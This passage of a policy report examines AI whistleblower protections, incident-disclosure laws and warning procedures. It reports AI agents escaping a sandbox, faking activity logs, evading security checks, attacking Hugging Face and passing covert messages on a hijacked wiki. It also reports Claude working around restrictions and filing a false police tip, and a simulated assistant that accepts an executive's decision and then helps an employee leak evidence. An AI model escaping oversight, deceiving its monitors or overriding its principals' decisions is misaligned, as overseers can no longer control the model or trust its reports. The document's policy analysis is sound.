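Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must also give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of the reports and responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The only officers and directors who don't get a summary are those an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

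The quarterly summaries are the law's best remedy for warnings that stop at a middle manager, because the company can't lawfully keep a report from the whole board. But the company writes the summaries and can soften them, and a model may launch between two summaries. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly summaries. OpenAI may provide both anyway, and the law applies whether or not the policy repeats it.

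Under the ban on retaliation, once an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule helps employees because companies rarely admit to retaliating. If any of the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway for mishandling sensitive information.

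### Criticisms of the California law

The Institute for Law & AI objects that nobody can be sure who counts as a covered employee. The definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. Contractors have no protection, though companies often hire them to test models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that the limits were a compromise to address companies' fears about trade secrets and unfair accusations. Those fears are a reason to restrict public disclosures, but a weak reason to leave contractors unprotected when they write confidentially to the attorney general. OpenAI has reduced the uncertainty by opening its anonymous reporting line to everyone.

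The threshold of 50 casualties is another problem. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers danger to even one person. The threshold also depends far more on the size of the harm than on its probability. A covered employee might be protected for reporting a 0.5% chance of 5,000 deaths but not a 90% chance of 40 deaths, even though the second danger would kill more people on average (36 rather than 25).

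Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that the law protects employees who report a danger before or after it causes harm. He seems to be right, although the newspaper suggests that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. Several kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that term defines which employees the law covers. The danger those employees report can still lie in the future, and they need only reasonable cause to believe in it. Even so, an employee who has to estimate casualties before knowing whether the law applies may stay quiet.

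The institute also notes that the law doesn't stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If 12 people saw a test result and only four of them are allowed to use the channel, the company has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. Opening the channel to all employees makes guessing harder, but a detailed report can still reveal who wrote it.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each violation of the ban on retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The institute itself replies that the employee can also sue, and a court can award damages or order the company to stop. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the new provisions do not specify back pay or punitive damages, which are standard in other whistleblower laws. San Francisco Public Press adds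 that the provisions do not address companies taking back shares, which OpenAI once threatened to do to departing staff.

The most serious weakness may be in government's ability to respond to warnings. The attorney general can act on a breach of the law but has no clear power to stop a lawful project, however dangerous. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites an AIWI survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. Worried employees were probably more likely to respond, but the unanimity is still striking. The attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. Ganz and Koch also complain that legislators removed protection for outside evaluators shortly before the bill passed, so a confidentiality agreement could silence an evaluator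 whose warning the company had ignored.

### Europe, Illinois and Congress

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the company and the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI repeats these conditions in an appendix for its European staff.

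In November 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened an online tool for confidential reports. An engineer in San Francisco can also use it, but it's doubtful that European law could do much if the engineer's American employer retaliated. METR (2026), a guide for AI company staff, notes that the EU's whistleblower directive gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have also committed to telling workers every year about their whistleblower policies.

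An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 largely copies California's protections, but METR points out that one provision forbids retaliation for reporting a violation in good faith and doesn't specify who must receive the report. That provision might therefore protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, although no court has yet considered the question.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than California's law by covering contractors and former employees and setting no minimum number of casualties. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with bipartisan support in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.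 But LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list the bill among enacted laws in August. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, senators would have to introduce it again.

### Evidence from companies and whistleblowers

The best large study of internal reporting is Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's "Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems" (2020). It covers nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose system Anthropic now uses for anonymous reports. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer lawsuits later. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

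Stubben and Welch's result suggests that executives shouldn't take a rise in reports as proof that their company is getting worse. The result doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws. Most of the reports also concerned ordinary workplace matters such as harassment or theft. A manager who can investigate a theft may be unable to determine whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

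Evidence about what happens to the people who report is much gloomier. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 43% had their careers harmed. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside it. The ranges reflect cases where the sources were inconclusive.

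Beri and Baker included only successful whistleblowers and famous cases, which could greatly distort the rate of retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report something and 120 suffer retaliation. If 10% of those 120 cases and 1% of the others become famous, there will be 12 famous cases with retaliation and about nine without. Retaliation would then appear in 58% of famous cases, though only 12% of the 1,000 employees suffered it. The shift towards outsiders may have a similar cause, because cases rarely become famous when the company fixes the problem after the first internal report.

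AIWI also cites SEC figures that offer weak support for the same conclusion. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of whistleblowers in the SEC's documented retaliation cases. These percentages describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who started internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. An employer also can't punish a report it doesn't know about. The figures are a good reason to consult a lawyer before making a serious report, as AIWI recommends, but a poor reason to avoid internal channels altogether.

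Beri and Baker recommend giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine, as the SEC does. The largest fine under California's law is $1 million per violation, so the reward for one violation would be at most $300,000. That is far less than the $2 million Kokotajlo put at risk, and he could not have been sure that there would be a fine.

AIWI's own collection is closer to the subject. It covers six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous cases from AI and technology companies. All six named people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed. Journalists made all 16 anonymous cases public between March 2025 and February 2026, and 11 of them concerned OpenAI or xAI.

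AIWI picked these 22 cases from more than 70, so they can't show how often speaking up works. AIWI also relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to corroborate them. Some of the named cases, such as Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, have little to do with frontier models. The collection shows that anonymity has limits. In one case, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out which employees could have leaked information to the press.

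### A lawful but dangerous plan

Suppose a company decides to release a model that helps skilled human hackers work much faster. The company has followed its safety framework and published everything the law requires. A tester thinks there is a 5% chance that criminals will use the model to cut power to a city and kill 200 people.

SB 53 would probably not protect the tester. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the institute concludes that this excludes attacks directed by a person, whatever their scale. The company also has not broken a law that the tester could report. The federal bill would be more useful because it covers failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. In Europe, the tester might argue that the release breaches the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks, and OpenAI's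 European appendix protects reports even when it is uncertain how the law applies.

Inside OpenAI, the tester could report the plan as a safety concern, but the compliance team could close the matter after finding that the chief executive had seen the evidence and decided. This procedure might not have helped the two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring either, since senior people had already considered their concern and put the schedule first. A panel like the nuclear regulator's would suit such cases better, because it judges whether the argument is correct as well as whether the right person made the decision. The panel could still side with the executives, but the executives would have to answer the tester's 5% estimate in writing.

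### When an AI model raises the alarm

Companies now give AI models access to messages and internal files, so a model may be the first to detect a problem. *‘This is AI out of control’* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, July 2026) described how Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in a simulation by Anthropic's researchers. The model played Atlas, an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team. Its instructions were to be helpful and honest, and to do the right thing even when that was hard. It then came across conflicting safety results for a model that the company was about to release.

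Atlas told its colleagues and then e-mailed a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas said it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to leak it and helped her do so.

Aengus Lynch, who led the research, called this an example of AI out of control, even if the motive was ethical. Nobody had told Atlas to leak anything or to coach Jenny, so Lynch found it hard to say who was accountable. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can build a scenario to get a particular outcome, and argued that Anthropic has an incentive to stress how dangerous these models are. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in a real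 office, though it does show that Claude is capable of it.

Atlas had a reporting line and used it to get an answer from the person entitled to decide. Whistleblower laws protect people, so they did not cover Atlas, which also had no job to lose. If the company was hiding a failed safety test, Jenny could probably have reported it to California's attorney general with full protection, provided she had reasonable cause to believe it. She should therefore have checked the files herself instead of relying on Atlas's account. SB 53 would not clearly have protected her if she had leaked the evidence to outsiders.

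There is a good case for giving models their own reporting line, because a model may read test logs that no employee has time for and has no bonus that depends on the launch. But it can send far more false alarms than any employee. If a company's assistant handled 50,000 tasks a day and wrongly suspected a cover-up in one of every 10,000, it would raise five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. If it also caught eight real cover-ups a year, only about one alarm in 230 would be right.

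A company could let the model report to a named person outside the team concerned, require that person to reply, and forbid the model from contacting anyone outside the company. For a decision by the chief executive, the recipient should be a member of the board's safety committee. Some cover-ups would still succeed, because the committee might be wrong or complicit. That risk is probably worth accepting while nobody can reliably tell a model with good judgment from one that has misread the evidence or is pursuing its own aim. If a model bypassed a refusal anyway, as Atlas did, the company would need to investigate both the new model and the assistant that reported it.

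## Laws that require companies to disclose risks to governments

An employee who takes a warning to California's attorney general does so by choice and may suffer for it. Mandatory disclosure laws require the company itself to report risks or incidents, whether or not anyone there wants to speak up. Companies may have to file risk reports, which describe harm that a model could do, as well as incident reports. Some laws also require an outside audit of whether the company has followed the law or its own safety framework. Risk reports are the easiest to word vaguely, because there is no event yet to compare them with.

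### What each law requires

California and the European Union have disclosure laws in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The American entries in the table come from the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three state laws cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

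| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Risk reports | Large developers summarise their assessments of risk from internal use every three months | As in California | As in California | Signatories of the code of practice report on a model before releasing it |
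| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay", with fixed deadlines in the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, plus the attorney general for incidents | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
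| Secrecy | Exempt from public records law, with a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | The same, from 2029 | Officials must protect confidential business information |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the company 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Internal use means a company's use of its own models, for example to write code or run research, which outsiders can hardly observe. California lets a company replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the office in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change.

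The states base their threshold on computing power, so a company that trains efficiently could build a dangerous model that falls below it. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require them to.

The penalties also differ. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

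### The Hugging Face attack under California's law

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect, but state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

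SB 53 applies to frontier models whether or not the public can use them, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. It therefore didn't matter that OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. The obstacle was the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", since nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

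Companies must report one kind of incident even when nobody is injured. It occurs when a model deceives the company to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and Constantin adds that they evaded automated security checks at both companies.

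There is therefore a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the incident. That argument could still fail, because agents that steal the answers to a test do not obviously make a catastrophe more likely. Snow gave his view before METR published its findings. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident involved deception. In practice, a company's own lawyers decide first whether an incident qualifies, and the office may never hear about the ones they rule out. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but OpenAI could choose what to tell them.

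### When the clock would have started

If the agents' escape had counted as an incident and all these rules had been in force, the deadline would have depended on which finding counted as the discovery.

| Finding that starts the clock | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May, staff see agents reach the internet | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
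| 27 June, responders identify the message board | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, responders find a compromised internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July, the alert that leads to Hugging Face | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. If the reporting period had started on 27 June, OpenAI could lawfully have waited until the middle of the attack to tell California, but would have had to tell New York and Illinois 11 days before the attack began. If the period had started on 19 July, every deadline would have fallen after OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. A shorter deadline is therefore most useful when the law also covers early signs of trouble.

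New York's and Illinois's laws have the same problem because they copy California's definition of an incident almost word for word. New York's act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The offices can pass reports to other government bodies, but none of the three laws requires the company or the state to tell the victim, so Hugging Face would still have had to find out for itself, as it did.

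OpenAI asked California to widen the law in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents downloaded four private code repositories, but probably not agents that vandalised a public website.

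In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for a definition that would include loss-of-control incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The recommendations came on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January.

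### Whether the European duty covers an unreleased model

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI has signed the code of practice that details this requirement. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the code's deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An attack on another company's servers fits the five-day rule fairly well, so the problem that California's law has with casualties doesn't arise in Europe.

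But Constantin argues that the duty applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the work. The act's definitions support this reading because they exclude models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Another paragraph of Article 55 could support a contrary reading. It requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release or use, and a company can hardly manage the risks of development while ignoring incidents that happen during it. This argument is decent as a reading of the law's purpose but weaker as a reading of its wording, because the paragraph on incidents does not mention development and neither paragraph applies to anything the definitions exclude.

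OpenAI may have had a duty to report either way, because its first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, a covered model was involved in the attack, and the company had to report at least that model's role.

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". His complaint shows that the duty to disclose had added little by then, but it doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI published its statement two days after the alert of 19 July and the code would have allowed five.

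The European Commission has confirmed receiving an OpenAI report about a different incident. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so it's also unclear whether either deadline applied.

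European incident reports are likely to be more informative than Californian ones. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the required contents, which include the chain of events, evidence of the model's involvement, an analysis of the root cause and any safeguards that failed. A Californian report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and a note on whether it involved internal use.

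### The case for mandatory disclosure

The argument for these laws is that companies learn of dangers first and will not always volunteer what they learn, and that officials can use the information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 on roughly these grounds. It argues that companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials then check the evidence and learn from it what later laws should cover. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

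Companies usually learn of risks first. In May, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were reaching the internet, and nobody in government did. But Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and outsiders found the wiki. A duty to report what a company has discovered therefore won't cover what it overlooks.

There is fairly strong evidence that companies don't always volunteer information. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told CalMatters in December 2025 that only three of the 13 companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards. The other developers may have had no escapes, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them. OpenAI's prompt statement about the attack on Hugging Face supports the case for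 voluntary disclosure, although Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier.

The most doubtful part of these laws is whether officials can use what they receive. Officials' main advantage is that they can compare reports from rival companies. In April, Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than asked. In May, OpenAI's agents got out without being asked to. A government office that knew the details of both incidents could have told every developer in June to check its test environments. No developer could have seen the whole pattern unless its rivals had chosen to share what they knew.

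### Objections to the case

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because the law leaves room for experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a good reason to require reports before imposing technical standards, but not to define incidents so narrowly, since the state can't build rules around demonstrated risks that companies don't have to report.

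Lawyers will write or at least edit these reports, and a careful lawyer discloses as little as the law allows. A company will probably be a little franker with an office that can't publish its figures. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, was more precise about the speed-up from AI in its private version than in its public one. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, so a vague summary would rarely break the law.

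Leaks are a more serious concern, since a detailed report could help a rival or a criminal. The states restrict access to internal-use summaries, and California and Illinois limit it to staff with a specific need to know. But secrecy also prevents other developers from learning from the reports. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did. Sending every developer a redacted account within a week or two would give them most of the benefit with less risk.

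The duty to report may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose a company's models cause ten incidents a year. Thorough monitoring finds eight of them and light monitoring finds two, and each report costs the company $2 million in legal work and official scrutiny. Reporting then costs $12 million a year more under thorough monitoring. If outsiders expose a third of the incidents that the company misses, light monitoring leads to two extra exposures a year. Each exposure would have to cost the company $6 million to cancel out the savings on reporting.

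Fines don't remove a company's incentive to avoid monitoring in California, because a company doesn't break the reporting rule by failing to report something it never discovered. The "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois is better because it stops a company that already has the facts from postponing its conclusion, but the company can still avoid collecting them. A legal duty to monitor would address this directly, so it is the most valuable part of OpenAI's proposal. Companies also have reasons to monitor for their own protection, as OpenAI did when its agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets.

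### Audits

The reliability of these reports depends on the company's honesty. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, and predicts that the state will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law appears to give the state only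 a redacted version too.

New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California took a preliminary step in September, when Newsom signed two acts that set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The November recommendations include requiring frontier developers to hire an auditor. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code already requires its signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

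Such an audit might have found OpenAI's failure to escalate the message board, if the auditor had sampled the right alert. But it would have happened up to a year late and tested OpenAI against a framework that OpenAI wrote. Illinois's auditors will be most useful for checking whether companies' reporting systems work at all.

### What the receiving offices have done

Bommasani thinks SB 53's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and on their resources. Those resources look limited so far. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where companies and the public can file confidential reports. In June, five months after the law took effect, the California Council on Science and Technology placed Michael Chen with the office as an adviser on frontier AI (CCST 2026). Chen used to work at METR and contributed to *Trust but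 Verify*, so the office chose well. But one specialist can't examine every large developer's summaries in much depth. California's justice department asked for $4.3 million to carry out its own duties under SB 53, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and the anonymised version may contain very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a legislator who oversees the subject can't tell whether companies are complying, the secrecy probably goes too far. The state office that receives companies' quarterly summaries could publish how many companies have filed them without revealing anything about a model.

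The European AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that its resources did not match its tasks, and it had struggled to get access to models including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission published a template for incident reports in November 2025. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's new office as having the power to make rules. The office will charge large developers for its running costs, which should make it easier to hire specialists than if it had to ask legislators for each post.

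### The federal government

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The Trump administration has opposed state rules, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging them. In February, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quoted Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calling it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing while telling states to do nothing too.

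The US government has since done a lot, mostly without disclosure laws. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

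The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Mythos returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Both Anthropic models were available again on 1 July. Investors and executives told Axios they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

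The withdrawals show that a government with the power to stop a release can get a company's attention within days, while a quarterly summary is unlikely to. They also weaken the voluntary framework, because a company that shows officials a frightening test result may lose a product for weeks and so has a reason to show them less. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. Early access tied to a release also would not have warned anyone about the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released it.

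The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand evidence after an incident. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

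Unlike mandatory reports, subpoenas can obtain documents that nobody wrote for a regulator. Internal e-mails written at the time are harder to soften than a summary drafted months later. But subpoenas arrive long after the event, and staff who expect one may put fewer worries in writing. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

### The false tip to Philadelphia's police

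On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

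In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. Their complaint is reasonable, because a convincing false tip could send detectives after an innocent person, and the police can't discount a machine's tip if they don't know a machine wrote it.

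None of the four sets of rules would clearly have helped. California's definition excludes the incident because nobody was hurt, and New York and Illinois will use the same definition. Haiku is also Anthropic's smallest line of models and may fall below the states' threshold for computing power. A tip that the site marked as spam would hardly count as serious harm under the European rules.

Even if a rule had covered the false tip and given Anthropic 72 hours to report it, the rule might have saved little time, because the 72 hours would have started only when somebody at the company noticed the tip. If detection took 57 of the 60 days, Anthropic could have met the deadline and the police would still have waited two months. If detection took a week, the rule would have cut the wait to ten days. Anthropic could show which case is closer to what happened by publishing the date its staff first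 saw the tip. A reporting law could require every company to give both the date of an incident and the date its staff first noticed it.

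## What makes a warning lead to a decision

A disclosure law can make a company report what it knows, but it doesn't make anyone act on the report. Whether anyone acts depends partly on how the person who found the problem words the warning, and partly on what the company decided before the warning arrived.

An actionable warning has five parts: a specific claim, evidence that the recipient can check, a trigger, a named person with decision rights, and a default. The trigger is a finding that the company agreed in advance would require a stated response. The person with decision rights has written authority to order a pause, a restriction or a restart. The default is what happens if nobody decides in time.

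### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose an employee tells a director that "monitoring is inadequate". The director can agree, disagree or promise to look into it, and the tests will continue in every case. The table adds the five parts to this warning one at a time, with invented details.

| Part | What the employee adds | What the director can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | "Nobody monitored 140 of last week's 400 test runs in which the new model could use tools." | Find out whether it is true |
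| Evidence | A list of the 140 runs and the search that produced it | Ask someone else to repeat the search |
| Trigger | "Our safety rules require us to stop any such run that nobody monitors." | Check whether the rule applies |
| Named person | "Ana Silva, who runs the test systems, may stop them." | Send the warning to one person who can act |
| Default | "If she hasn't decided by 5 p.m. on Thursday, the unmonitored runs stop." | Ask her to overrule the default openly, or let it take effect |

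The specific claim is more useful than the word "inadequate" because it could be shown to be false. Since the director can check the listed runs, they don't have to decide whether the employee is credible or merely excitable. The trigger means the director only has to establish whether the company is breaking its own rule. Otherwise, they would have to weigh the value of monitoring against the launch date, and would tend to favor the launch date.

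The default probably matters most, because without one, a director who wants the tests to continue can just leave the e-mail unanswered. If the tests instead stop when nobody replies, somebody has to put their name to the decision to continue.

An employee can write the claim and gather the evidence alone, but the company has to supply the trigger, the decision rights and the default. Without these, an employee who sets a deadline for a superior is only making a demand. The two OpenAI employees whose e-mails executives reportedly set aside may have written excellent warnings and still had no rule to cite.

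A company should accept a warning that lacks some of the parts and give somebody senior the job of completing it. The staff who noticed agents using a message board in May 2026 had found something new, so they could hardly have supplied a probability of harm.

### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI announced new rules in August, in its technical report on the attack and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Software monitors a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show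 conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. If the alert of 27 June had led to such a page, the on-call staff would have had to show that the message board was harmless, which they could hardly have done in half an hour.

The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Since 7 August it has also covered every other use of the Astra model with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a lot if nobody acts on the alerts.

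Much of the rest was still unfinished in August. OpenAI was developing triggers graded by severity, with a stated response for each level. They would cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another organisation's security. The company also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The trigger for coordination between agents would have covered the message board, but it is easy to write a trigger for an incident that has already happened, and a list based on that incident may not cover future ones.

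OpenAI wrote only that it expected its teams to pause the work if problems were unresolved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* overstated this default by reporting that the pause would be automatic. The company was still building a way to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page.

### The price of stopping by default

Most alerts are probably false, so a default pause will mostly interrupt harmless work. Suppose, for illustration, that staff get 20 alerts a month, 19 of them false, that they can't clear any in time to prevent a pause, and that each pause lasts three hours. The company then loses 57 hours to false alarms for each real alert. The table also assumes that an hour of paused work costs $100,000, and its last column includes the three hours lost to the real alert.

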